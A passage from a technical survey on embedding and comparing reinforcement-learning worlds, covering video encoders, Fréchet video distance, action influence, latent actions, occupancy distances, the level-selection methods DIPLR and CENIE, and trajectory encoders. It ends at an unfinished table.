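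Both V-JEPA encoders led to success in nearly all of the 60 episodes with clear images, while VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism failed in about two thirds. The V-JEPA encoders kept roughly nine tenths of their success rate on a third task, opening a window, which the predictor had not been trained on. On that task, VideoMAEv2 failed in all 40 episodes and VideoPrism succeeded in five.

This is good evidence that V-JEPA's features contain what a planner needs in a simulated world. It is weaker evidence that they would work for a map of worlds, because the predictor received hundreds of vectors laid out across the image, and averaging them into one would discard much of that layout.

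### Motion or a series of positions

A probe could detect motion from an encoder's features even if no single feature represents motion, which weakens probe results as evidence that the encoder records it. For example, an encoder might have one feature for "object on the left" and another for "object on the right", and a probe could combine the two to detect leftward movement.

*Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) uses videos that rule this out. A white ball moves across a plain grey background, and nothing else changes between frames. The ball's starting points are spread evenly over an area larger than the screen, so in every frame it is equally likely to be at any point on the screen, whatever path it follows.

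For each feature, let ψ(t) be its activation at the ball's location in frame t, and let τ(t) be a property of the motion, such as speed. The covariance of the two within a video of T frames is

C = (1/T) Σ ψ(t)(τ(t) − τ̄),

where τ̄ is the average of τ over the video. If the feature depends only on the ball's current position, its expected activation is the same number μ in every frame. The expected covariance is then (μ/T) Σ (τ(t) − τ̄), which is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. A covariance that differs reliably from zero over many videos therefore shows that the feature uses more than the current position.

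With 3,000 videos, the test flagged 28.7% of the coordinates in V-JEPA 2's final layer, 55.5% in TimeSformer's and 70.3% in VideoMAE's. It flagged none in DINOv2, which processes images separately. The results show that all three video encoders contain features of motion itself, but the percentages don't rank them, because the test can miss features that respond to other kinds of motion.

It is less clear whether those features matter for recognising actions. The same researchers separated each model's embedding into thousands of finer features, erased the ones that had responded to the ball's motion in the test, and measured accuracy on Something-Something v2. For V-JEPA 2, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 57.8%, but erasing features that had responded little to the motion lowered it further, to 54.0%. The motion features mattered more in a version of VideoMAE trained further on the dataset,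 where erasing them lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 57.2% and erasing the other set lowered it to 60.2%. For TimeSformer, the two results were within a point of each other.

The classifiers may infer movement from positions, or they may use motion features that the ball videos did not reveal. Either way, finding motion features in an encoder does not show that its output depends mainly on them.

### Distances between sets of clips

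A developer may want to compare all the episodes from one world with all those from another. A common tool for comparing sets of clips is Fréchet video distance (FVD), which researchers mostly use to compare generated videos with real ones. It summarises each set's embeddings by their mean μ and covariance Σ, a table of how the coordinates vary together, and computes

FVD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

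where Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. If each embedding is a single number with standard deviation σ, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². A low score means that the two sets have similar averages and similar variety.

The usual encoder for FVD is I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions on Kinetics-400, where objects and backgrounds are often enough to identify the action. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) showed how this affects FVD in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*. They warped every frame of a set of videos in the same way, which gave an FVD of 317.10 from the originals. They then used slightly weaker warping that changed from frame to frame, so the picture visibly wobbled. This gave an FVD of 310.52, which is better because lower is better, although most people would find the wobbling videos worse.

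In a larger test that matched the quality of individual frames, adding the wobble raised FVD by 3.6% to 35.7%, depending on the dataset. One type of wobble raised FVD five times as much with VideoMAE-v2 features as with I3D features.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, worked out which parts of the embedding produce the distance. They treat FVD as the cost of moving one set's distribution onto the other's in the cheapest way. If that moves a point x to T(x), the share belonging to a direction w is

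FD(w) = E[(wᵀ(x − T(x)))²],

the average squared movement along w. The shares of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance. Lee and Kim identified the ten directions that respond most to a constant blur, which they treat as appearance, and the ten that respond most when the blur starts to vary between frames, which they treat as flicker. The two groups overlap, so their shares can count some of the distance twice.

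For flickering clips, the appearance directions carried 66% of the distance under I3D and the flicker directions 27%, compared with 18% and 61% under VideoMAE-v2. Lee and Kim also tested clips from ModelScope, a text-to-video generator. Under I3D, appearance carried 29% and flicker 15%, while under VideoMAE-v2 each carried just under 10%. Most of the difference between ModelScope's clips and real ones therefore lay outside both groups of directions.

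An encoder can detect flicker without detecting the order of frames, since a clip flickers just as much when it plays backwards. That may be why VideoMAE does well in these tests and poorly on reversal. A developer could use FVD with VideoMAE features to look for worlds whose objects wobble or drift, but the distance between successful episodes in BASE and REVERSED might still be low.

### Minutes of play and missing actions

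Video encoders work on short clips. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 first on 16-frame clips and later on clips of up to 64 frames. At 24 frames per second, 64 consecutive frames last 2.7 seconds, so a one-minute episode spans more than 22 of these clips. Spreading the 64 frames over the minute leaves almost a second between them. A one-second coin pickup then appears in only one or two frames, which may show the coin but not the agent taking it.

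Feeding every frame to the encoder takes a lot of computation because attention relates every block to every other. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, a 32-frame clip has 9,216 blocks. A 1,440-frame episode would have 45 times as many blocks and about 2,000 times as many pairs of blocks to relate.

The simplest alternative is to embed each window separately and average the results. That keeps the motion within each window but loses the order of the windows. An agent that picks up a key and then opens a door can have nearly the same average as one that opens the door first, even if only the first agent earns a reward. Brief events also remain diluted, since each window has less than a twentieth of the weight.

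Storing the window vectors in sequence avoids both problems, but researchers then need a way to align episodes in which agents work at different speeds. Overlapping the windows helps when an important event falls on the boundary between two windows.

The visual style of a generated world may also cause problems for the encoders. Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source of training video partly to reduce cartoon-style and clip-art material, and many generated worlds look like that. The encoders can work with simulated images. In Alrasheed and colleagues' robot simulation, linear probes on the four encoders located objects to within about 10 to 21 millimetres on average, compared with 84 for a probe on raw pixels. However, that result doesn't show how well the encoders would handle hand-drawn scenes.

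The last problem is that video does not record the agent's actions, and a better or larger encoder would not solve it. A straight walk in BASE and the same walk in CARRIED, where the floor moves the agent, have identical frames, so any encoder that receives only frames gives them identical embeddings.

Assran and colleagues added actions in a later version, V-JEPA 2-AC. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video and the arm's recorded movements. The predictor uses those movements to estimate the next frame's features, but the encoder never receives the movements, so its embedding of a clip is the same as before. Separating BASE from CARRIED requires a record of which buttons the agent pressed.

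## Adding actions: comparing worlds by what an agent does and where it goes

A log of button presses distinguishes BASE from CARRIED, where the floor carries the agent to the right, only if the agent presses the wrong button at least once. An agent that presses right four times produces the same frames and log in both worlds. If it presses left in cell 3, the records differ because it ends up in cell 2 in BASE and in cell 4 in CARRIED.

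Comparing dynamics requires evidence of what different actions do in the same state, so adding a column of actions to each trajectory is not enough.

### How much an action changes the next state

Conditional mutual information measures how much the action matters in a given state. If S′ is the next state and A the action, then in state s

I(S′; A | S = s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | s, A),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome in bits. An outcome with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state before the action is known, and the second is what remains afterwards.

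Suppose an agent in cell 3 presses each button half the time. In BASE it lands in cell 2 or cell 4 with equal probability, so the first term is 1 bit. The button determines the cell, so the second term is 0 and the information is 1 bit. In CARRIED the agent always lands in cell 4, so both terms are 0 and the information is 0.

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use this measure to detect when a robot arm can move an object. They sample actions uniformly instead of following the robot's own policy, which could hide its influence. In BASE, for example, an agent that always presses right would give 0 bits even though the buttons work. Seitzer et al. prove that every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability leads to the same conclusion about whether the agent has influence. The number of bits can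 still vary, and pressing right 90% of the time gives only 0.47 bits in cell 3 of BASE.

The second term of the formula keeps randomness from counting as influence. If a floor threw the agent left or right at random, there would be 1 bit of uncertainty about the next cell, but knowing which button the agent pressed would not reduce it, so the information would be 0. Seitzer and colleagues tested detectors in a simulated task where a robot picks up an object, scoring them by average precision, for which 1 is perfect. Their measure scored 0.96, and a detector based on entropy alone scored 0.73. In a simpler sliding task, the scores were 0.98 and 0.47.

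For continuous states they train a network to predict the distribution of next states from the current state and action. They then give it K random actions in one state and measure how far each prediction lies from the average prediction:

Ĉ(s) = (1/K) Σᵢ KL( p(s′ | s, aᵢ) ‖ (1/K) Σₖ p(s′ | s, aₖ) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The method needs each object's coordinates, which a world written as code can supply but a video world can't.

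Averaging the measure over a world's states gives one coordinate for an embedding of dynamics. CARRIED gets 0 bits, and BASE, REDRAWN, REVERSED and COIN all get 1, which is the right grouping. But the coordinate is too coarse to distinguish BASE from a corridor with the two buttons swapped, which would also get 1 bit even though an agent trained in BASE would walk the wrong way in it. A fuller description has to record where each action leads as well as how much it matters.

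### Branching from one frame

The direct way to find out where actions lead is to start several runs from the same moment and take different actions in each. These runs are called counterfactual rollouts because each shows what would have happened under a different choice. In a code world, a developer saves the state and restores it before each branch. For video worlds, *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) showed sets of videos that begin with the same frame and diverge as a player takes different actions. Subtracting one branch's embedding from another's removes the scenery they share.

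Chance events complicate the comparison. In one outtake that Parker-Holder and colleagues published, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. If it had appeared in only one of two branches, it would have looked like the effect of a button press.

Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, propose to remove chance from the comparison. A video generator computes each frame from the earlier frames, the action and a set of random numbers ε:

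xₖ₊₁ = G(x₀, …, xₖ, aₖ, εₖ).

They store the random numbers from the first branch and reuse them in the second, so only the actions differ. Any difference between the branches is then caused by the actions, but it may not make sense. For example, a generator might change a distant cloud when the player turns left. To catch such errors, they compare the branches with a simulator that shows which parts of the picture the action should affect. This check fails when the camera moves, because every pixel changes. So far they have demonstrated the method only in a small grid world, and larger experiments are still to come.

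A developer who uses another company's generator may be unable to control its random numbers, but can instead repeat each branch with several seeds. If a branch's embedding is a fixed vector μ for its action plus independent noise with total variance σ², then the average squared distance is ‖μₐ − μ_b‖² + 2σ² between branches with actions a and b, and 2σ² between branches with the same action. Subtracting 2σ² leaves ‖μₐ − μ_b‖², the effect of the action.

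*StrideWorld* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video models, applies this kind of branching on a large scale. From each of 140 starting views, every model receives each of six movement commands for 16 steps, under three random seeds, which gives 2,520 videos per model. The distance the camera moves in a single step varied widely between models. Worlds from two generators could therefore seem to have different dynamics only because "forward" moves the camera half a metre in one and two metres in the other. The benchmark uses the first four steps of each run to calibrate the stride.

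The effects also need to be measured separately for each action, because an average over all actions would hide differences between them. According to *WorldMark* (2026), another benchmark, some models follow commands to move sideways or forwards almost perfectly but barely respond to commands to turn.

The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) cautions that current models rely mainly on statistical correlations and can produce plausible videos in which causes and effects don't match. This is a reason not to treat a counterfactual rollout as evidence about the real world. The mismatch matters less for a map of generated worlds, because an agent that trains in a generated world learns from the generator's responses whether or not they are realistic.

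### Inferring actions from video

Some recordings, such as videos of people playing games, have no action log. A latent action model infers a substitute from the frames, using two networks trained together. The inverse model takes two successive frames, o and o′, and produces a short code z, the latent action. The forward model takes only o and z and predicts the second frame as ô′. Training minimises ‖o′ − ô′‖². Because the code has little capacity, it should hold only what the forward model can't predict from o, which is the agent's action when little else in the scene changes.

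In BASE, three latent-action codes would be enough: moved left, moved right and stayed put. In CARRIED, every step would get the code for "moved right", whichever button the agent pressed. Latent actions, like video encoders, therefore don't distinguish a walk in CARRIED from a successful walk in BASE.

Latent actions also absorb changes the agent did not cause. *Segment to Focus* (2026) divides the state into a part the agent controls and a part that changes independently. The second frame shows both, and the forward model receives information about either change only through the latent action z. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove for linear models that if the independent part varies in every direction of the observation space, no code that minimises the training error can leave it out.

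They also tested a nonlinear model on robot videos, using pairs of clips in which two different robots make the same movement. The inverse model inferred a code from robot A's first frame and robot B's second frame, and the forward model used that code to predict what followed A's first frame. The output looked like robot B, so the code contained the robot's appearance as well as its movement. A code for the movement alone would have produced robot A in its new position. The output's accuracy was 7.3 decibels below that of a normal prediction when compared with A's true second frame, but only 1.9 decibels below when compared with B's.

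In videos of everyday life, what counts as an action is less clear. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) give swaying leaves as an example of noise that a code can capture. Their model also encoded a person walking into the room, which they could transfer to other videos. Encoding such events is useful for generating video, but in a map of worlds it would mix up what an agent can do with what happens around it.

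Garrido and colleagues limit the code's capacity by making it sparse, adding noise or restricting it to a fixed set of values. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* that this limit determines how much the code can hold but not which changes it holds. They placed simulated robots in front of natural videos, froze either the robot's motion or the background's, and measured how much the code changed. The background accounted for 76% of the combined change in LAPO, a model that predicts pixels, and 40% in LAOM, which predicts learned features.

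The new model reduced this to 9%. It compresses each frame into a small vector and trains that vector to pick out its own frame from nearby frames of the same video. Scenery that appears in all of those frames doesn't help tell them apart, so the vector tends to record the robot's pose. But real action labels still helped more. LAOM with 128,000 labels matched or beat the new model's accuracy at recovering the true actions in all four tasks. A developer who runs agents in generated worlds already has every button press and should store them.

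### Occupancy and the distance between two footprints

Single steps don't show where an agent ends up after many of them. Occupancy does. For a policy π, the occupancy of a state-action pair is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the probability of finding the agent in state s taking action a, averaged over time with later moments counting less. The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1 over an endless episode. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls occupancy a policy's "footprint". For a successful walk in BASE with γ = 0.9, rescaled to four presses, the footprint is 29% on pressing right in cell 1, then 26%, 24% and 21% for cells 2, 3 and 4. Without discounting, each gets 25%.

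If the same policy runs in two worlds, any difference between its footprints comes from the worlds, apart from chance. Measuring the difference takes a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance treats each distribution as a pile of sand and finds the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other:

W(P, Q) = min E[d(x, y)],

where the minimum is over all ways of matching sand at x in the first pile with sand at y in the second, and d is the distance between the two places.

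In one corridor, with cells numbered from 0, the agent spends equal time in cells 0 to 3. In another, it spends equal time in cells 0 to 9. If sand represents the agent's time, each of the first four cells holds 25% of the sand, which must be moved so that each of the ten cells holds 10%. In the plan with the shortest average distance, no sand moves left, so that distance is the difference between the mean positions, 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 cells.

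The Kullback–Leibler divergence would not work here, because it compares probabilities place by place. It is infinite in one direction, since the agent never enters cells 4 to 9 of the first corridor. In the other direction it is ln 2.5, or about 0.92, no matter how far away the six extra cells are.

### DIPLR: choosing levels where the agent's path differs

Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, used this distance to choose training worlds. Their method, DIPLR, is a form of unsupervised environment design, in which a "teacher" program selects worlds, called levels, for a "student" agent. Earlier teachers favoured levels with high learning potential, an estimate of how much more reward the agent could earn there. This can fill the training set with near-copies of one hard level.

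DIPLR keeps a limited store of levels and repeats the following steps:

1. The current agent plays every stored level, and the program records its state-action pairs.
2. About half the time, a random generator proposes a new level. The agent plays it without learning from it.
3. The program computes the Wasserstein distance between the new level's pairs and those of each stored level, and keeps the smallest. A copy of one stored level thus scores 0, however far it is from the others.
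4. It ranks the levels by this smallest distance and by learning potential, and combines the two rankings into a probability of being played again. If the new level's probability is high enough, it replaces the lowest-ranked stored level.
5. The rest of the time, the agent trains on a stored level drawn with these probabilities. The program then discards the old trajectories and collects new ones, since the agent has changed.

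The researchers give three reasons against the simpler approach of encoding the level itself, for instance by its settings, and comparing the codes. First, an encoding of the level does not include the moves the agent makes through it. Second, settings leave out randomness. In BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, eight numbers control the terrain, but two levels with the same numbers can be very different. Third, distances between settings depend on how each setting is scaled, and the scaling has to be worked out again for every kind of world.

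The first reason is the strongest. The second applies to a short list of settings, but not to a complete map of the terrain. The third partly applies to DIPLR too, because the distance d between state-action pairs depends on the weights given to a metre, a joint angle and a button press.

On mazes designed by people, DIPLR's agents scored more than 20% higher overall than agents trained with PLR, the leading method based on learning potential. They also did better on BipedalWalker and a car-racing game. A version that used distance alone matched or beat PLR in the mazes and beat it on five of six BipedalWalker tests. The distance therefore captures differences between levels that matter for training. These results don't show that it groups levels by task, because the goal never changed within any of the three games.

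*Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023) uses a related method that compares levels only by what the agent sees. The method picks a few observations that best represent each level and compares them by cosine similarity. This takes less computation, but it leaves out the agent's actions and the time it spends in each place.

### CENIE: scoring a level against everything the agent has done

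DIPLR compares every level with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of levels. For 100,000 worlds, it would compute about 5 billion distances. A developer could instead measure each world's distance to 50 fixed reference worlds, which requires computing 5 million distances and gives each world a vector of 50 numbers.

Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid pairwise comparison. They also object that DIPLR considers only the levels currently stored, so a level can count as different even if the agent practised the same skills earlier on levels the program has since dropped.

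Their method, CENIE, pools the state-action pairs from recent training and fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds. The agent then plays a new level, and the level's novelty is the average surprise of its n state-action pairs under the model:

novelty = −(1/n) Σₜ ln p(xₜ).

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.24 to each of four familiar pairs and 0.01 to each of four rare ones. A level with only familiar pairs scores −ln 0.24 = 1.43. If half its pairs are rare, it scores 3.02. The pool has a fixed size and drops the oldest pairs first, so experiences the agent hasn't had for a long time count as novel again.

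Teoh and colleagues added CENIE to PLR, giving novelty and learning potential equal weight. In a maze far larger than any in training, the agents' success rate rose from under 10% to nearly 50%. On 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, agents trained with the combination scored 553 on average, compared with 499 for DIPLR and 392 for PLR. Agents trained with novelty alone averaged 465, so novelty works best as a supplement to learning potential.

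The agents also visited more of the state-action space in BipedalWalker, where their coverage rose from 43.4% to 55.3%, measured on a two-dimensional projection divided into cells. But higher coverage didn't always mean better transfer. Agents trained with ACCEL, a rival method that makes levels harder in small steps, covered only 42.5% without CENIE and 47.6% with it, and both groups transferred better than agents trained with the PLR methods.

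CENIE's novelty score is a single number that changes with the agent's history. Two new worlds can be equally novel and have nothing in common, so the score can't show which worlds are similar. A developer could instead build an embedding from the mixture model behind the score, by listing the share of a world's state-action pairs that falls in each of the model's components.

### Which agent, which order and which features

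Occupancy, like any record of an episode, depends on the policy. The table gives the distance, in cells, between BASE and each of its four variants. Each state-action pair is the agent's cell and the button it presses, and every press counts equally.

| Compared with BASE | Action information in cell 3 (BASE: 1 bit) | Distance, agent always presses right | Distance, agent always presses left |
|---|---|---|---|
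| REDRAWN | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| REVERSED | 1 bit | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| CARRIED | 0 bits | 0 | 1.5 |
| COIN | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

In CARRIED, an episode reveals that the floor moves if the agent presses left, but not if it presses right. DIPLR's measure of similarity depends on the current agent by design, because it is used to choose that agent's next training level. On a map of worlds, this dependence would move every point each time the agent improved, so a mapmaker should run a fixed set of agents that differ in skill and habits, including one that acts at random.

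Footprints, like averaged frames, discard the order of events unless the state records some of it. A state that includes "has the key" distinguishes trying a door before finding the key from opening it afterward, but a camera image may not. Networks trained to compress whole trajectories can retain more of the sequence.

Another difficulty is that both worlds need the same kinds of states and actions. BASE and REDRAWN have a distance of 0 in the table because the states are cell numbers. If the states were pixels, the forest and the ice cave would be far apart. Researchers therefore choose which features define a state, and this determines which situations count as the same. For example, one experiment in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) records a ball's position but not its velocity, so a ball at rest and a ball moving quickly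 through the same point count as one state.

Teoh and colleagues use features from an image network for the racing game and the agent's own memory for the mazes. The image features have the same problems as frame embeddings, such as sensitivity to scenery. Teoh and colleagues warn that noise can also be mistaken for novelty, as with a television that shows random static and never becomes familiar.

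Some newer work describes behaviour in words instead, so worlds with unrelated states can share one vocabulary. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 40 trajectories from each of 200 environments, half from a small model and half from a stronger one, to capture both failures and successes. A language model divided each trajectory into abilities such as "identifying the target position". An environment's profile records how often each ability occurs and how often one follows another, so it keeps some of the order that occupancy loses.

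Zhu and colleagues then picked environments one at a time, favouring those that added new abilities. They penalised similar profiles and pairs of environments whose training updates pulled the agent in opposite directions. The 30 selected environments covered all 72 core abilities, and training on them could give better results than training on all 200. Because the selection also used the training updates, the improvement can't be attributed to the profiles alone.

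Other recent methods for choosing levels rely on success rates. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) prioritizes levels the agent solves only some of the time, and *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) describes the agent by its performance in a fixed set of test environments.

### The missing reward

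The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for a map of tasks. COIN and BASE have the same dynamics, so a straight walk to the door leaves the same record in both, apart from the rewards, and the distance is 0. The distance is also 0 for the agent that always presses left, and it would be 0 for any other fixed policy that ignores rewards.

The distance between REVERSED and BASE is above 0 only because their agents start at opposite ends. If BASE's agent started in cell 3, moving the reward from cell 5 to cell 1 would reverse the task, but the distance between the two versions would still be 0.

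The reason is visible in the formula for expected return. Over an endless episode, if the reward depends on the state and action,

E[G] = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a).

Occupancy gives ρ, but two worlds with the same ρ can have any two reward functions R. Teoh and colleagues' novelty score needs no rewards, which they count as an advantage, and it is one for exploration. But a map of incentives based on that score would put a world that rewards agents for reaching the door at the same point as one that rewards them for collecting coins, if both had the same ρ.

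Adding each step's reward to the state-action pair would separate BASE from COIN for the direct walker, which earns its reward on the fourth press in one world and the third in the other. It would not separate them for the agent that always presses left, which earns nothing in either world. Detecting a reward requires policies that reach it, usually many of them.

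## Encoders trained on trajectories

A trajectory encoder is a network that takes a sequence of observations and actions from an episode, sometimes with rewards, and produces one vector. It learns how to summarise the episode, whereas occupancy and action information are formulas that a researcher chooses in advance.

Every encoder needs a way to compress episodes of different lengths into a vector of fixed size. A recurrent network reads one step xₜ at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). The final memory, or the average of the memories from every step, becomes the episode's vector. A transformer relates all the steps to each other, and researchers often append an extra token whose output serves as the vector. A set encoder embeds each step separately and combines the results without regard to order. Researchers can also do without an encoder by starting from an arbitrary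 vector and adjusting it until a decoder network can reproduce the episode from it.

The training objective largely determines what information the vector holds, within the limits set by the architecture. If a network can reach a low loss without encoding the colour of the walls, training does little to make it encode that colour.

### Reconstructing transitions

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning*, needed to measure the distance between tasks so that they could give an agent practice tasks leading up to a hard one. Their tasks are mazes with different goal positions. The straight-line distance between two goals is a poor measure because a wall may separate them.

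Their method, ACRL, uses a variational autoencoder. For each transition (s, a, r, s′), the encoder produces a bell-shaped distribution over vectors z. Two decoders then try to recover the reward and the next state from a sample of z. Training minimises

L = −log p(r | z) − log p(s′ | z) + KL(q(z | s, a, r, s′) ‖ p(z)).

The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction, and the third keeps the encoder's distribution q close to a fixed one, p. To embed an episode, ACRL multiplies the distributions of all its transitions. With means μₜ and variances σₜ², each coordinate of the product has the mean

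μ = Σ(μₜ/σₜ²) / Σ(1/σₜ²),

a weighted average in which the transitions with the least uncertainty count most.

This average ignores order, as pooled frames do, but loses less because each transition contains the states before and after an action. A successful walk in BASE includes "cell 3, right, cell 4", and one in REVERSED includes "cell 3, left, cell 2". Wen and colleagues argue that an unordered set of transitions is enough to infer a world's rules. That is true only if the state includes everything that affects what comes next, such as whether the agent holds a key.

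ACRL's decoders receive only z, which is a weakness for mapping worlds. They can't recover the next state unless z records where the agent was, so z mixes the agent's route with the world's rules. If the decoders also received s and a, z would only have to supply the rules.

Wen and colleagues tested ACRL in eight grid mazes, some with keys, locked doors and lava, against seven alternatives that included random practice and no curriculum. Agents trained with ACRL reached a return of 0.75 on the target task sooner. Removing either decoder made the results worse. In one maze, the goals at (5, 2) and (7, 2) are two cells apart but on opposite sides of a wall, while (5, 8) is six cells from (5, 2) and on the same side. The embedding placed (5, 2) nearer to (5, 8) than to (7, 2), which matches how hard it is to get from one goal to another.

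They gave the task vectors in this maze only two coordinates, so they were bound to find that the vectors vary along only two dimensions. They still take this finding as a sign that the network has learned an ordinary Euclidean geometry.

ACRL trains its encoder only on episodes with a return above a threshold, because an agent that fails may be acting almost at random. A map of generated worlds made with this filter would leave out or misplace worlds that are broken or that the agent can't yet solve.

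### Contrasting matched and unmatched episodes

Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, moves the vectors of matching items together and those of other items apart. If the matching items are two segments of the same episode, the encoder can match them by anything that stays constant within an episode and varies between episodes. That includes the task, but also the lighting and the agent's habit of turning left. The choice of pairs therefore defines what counts as similar.

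*BIT-Nav* (Jonna, Gurram and colleagues, 2026) matches paths that have the same start and goal, to give a robot's vision-language model a compact memory of the robot's movements. The encoder receives seven numbers for each step: the robot's position in two coordinates, the sine and cosine of its heading, the latest change in heading, and two flags for moving forward and turning. It receives no images. A recurrent network processes the steps in both directions, and its hidden states are averaged and compressed to 128 numbers.

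The training data consist of 3,600 start-goal pairs with ten different paths each. A batch contains all ten paths for six pairs, so every path i has nine matches and 50 non-matches. Its loss is

Lᵢ = −(1/9) Σⱼ log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/0.07) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/0.07) ],

where j runs over the nine matches and k over all 59 other paths. If every path had the same vector, the loss would be ln 59, or 4.08. If matches coincided and non-matches were far away, it would be close to ln 9, or 2.20.

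The encoder lowers this loss by discarding whatever differs among the ten paths, such as detours, extra turns and length. A developer looking for worlds where agents waste time would want that information.

Nearest-neighbour search was poor at finding a path's matches when the input was only the two movement flags, and much better after Jonna and colleagues added position. The improvement is unsurprising, because the position at the last step is almost enough to identify the path's group.

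They then connected the frozen encoder to a frozen language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, through a small trained network, and asked it questions about random paths of 20 to 124 steps. The model was 83% accurate on whether the robot ended up facing left or right of its starting direction. The same model was about 7% accurate both with no history and with the full list of actions as text, because it kept answering "same". The encoder's inputs include the heading, so this result shows that the vector preserved the information but doesn't show that the encoder can infer it.

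Accuracy in identifying the most frequent action was between 42% and 53% with the encoder, depending on path length. With the text history, it fell from 68% on the shortest paths to 37% on the longest. The encoder represented 124 steps in 41 tokens, while the text history used 903. Jonna and colleagues have not yet reported results on standard navigation benchmarks.

The way BIT-Nav calculates position is a serious problem for comparing worlds, because the embedding would reflect an agent's commands but not their effects. BIT-Nav adds 0.25 metres for every "forward" command, whether or not the robot moved, so an agent pushing against a wall would appear to walk through it. In the corridor, the same method would record an agent in CARRIED that presses left as moving left, although the floor takes it to the right.

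### Predicting the next action

An encoder can also learn by predicting what the agent will do in each state. Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, fit one vector to each episode instead of computing it with an encoder. A shared network F takes a state s and an episode vector z, and predicts the action. The vector acts by scaling and shifting the values inside the network. For continuous actions, the loss is essentially

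L = Σₜ ‖aₜ − F(sₜ; z)‖² + λ‖z‖²,

where the last term keeps z small. During training, F and the vectors change together. For a new episode, F stays fixed, and 40 rounds of adjustment find the 64 numbers that best explain the agent's actions. Episodes of any length fit this scheme, since each is just a set of state-action examples.

The method, Behavioral INR, is meant to identify which agent is acting. Kang and Narasimhan warn that an encoder might recognise an agent by the states it visits, or by its most frequent actions, without recording how its actions depend on the state. They therefore test the same agents in states or contexts held out of training. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the agent. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and the larger Hopper test has more and longer episodes.

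| Method | Hopper | Hopper, 20× | Formula 1 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on unordered state-action pairs | 100% | 76.3% | 14.3% | 69.6% |
| Recurrent network | – | – | 15.1% | 66.5% |
| Discrete codes | – | – | 10.6% | 49.3% |
| Histogram of state-action clusters | – | – | 11.9% | 48.6% |
| Transformer on ordered history | 100% | 61.8% | 11.9% | 67.6% |
| Diffusion model on ordered history | 100% | 50.0% | 7.1% | 58.0% |
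| Behavioral INR | 100% | 100% | 19.0% | 50.2% |

Behavioral INR did best on the larger Hopper test and on Formula 1, where guessing among 21 drivers would be right 4.8% of the time. The Hopper figures come from only two training runs. Behavioral INR did poorly on chess, where openings recur and players can be recognised by repeated moves. Kang and Narasimhan also tested recordings of people operating robot arms, but their two sets of figures for the same split rank the methods differently, so those results are hard to use.

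A low prediction error doesn't guarantee a useful vector. On the larger Hopper test, the transformer on unordered pairs predicted actions with a lower median error than Behavioral INR (0.313 against 0.398), but it was worse at separating the agents.

The objective has the wrong target for mapping worlds. If the states are cell numbers, an agent that always presses right gives the same training examples in BASE, REDRAWN, CARRIED and COIN, so the loss does not distinguish the four worlds. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) adds some information about consequences. Its encoder turns a set of state-action pairs into a vector trained to predict both the agent's actions and its returns under several objectives. This can separate agents that earn different returns, but it needs the returns as training data.

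### Removing noise from a window

Diffusion models learn to undo damage. Training takes a clean piece of trajectory τ₀, adds random noise ε to make

τₖ = √ᾱₖ τ₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε,

and teaches a network to estimate the noise by minimising ‖ε − ε̂(τₖ, k)‖². The number k sets the noise level, and ᾱₖ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains. The network can estimate the noise in one step better if it uses the neighbouring steps, so its internal features come to reflect how states follow one another.

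Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, use those features to train agents from a single expert episode that shows states but no actions. They first train a diffusion model on a large collection of mostly poor episodes, cut into overlapping windows of 32 steps. They then keep the first half of the network as an encoder. Each window in the collection earns a reward according to its distances d₁, …, d₁₀ from the ten nearest expert windows:

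r = −(1/10) Σᵢ log(1 + dᵢ).

An agent then trains on the collection with these rewards. The table compares this method, TGE, with other ways of measuring distance from the expert. Each score is an average over four simulated robots, on a scale where about 100 is expert level.

| Distance between | Medium-quality data | Random data plus 30 expert episodes | Medium-quality data plus 30 expert episodes |
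|---|---|---|---|
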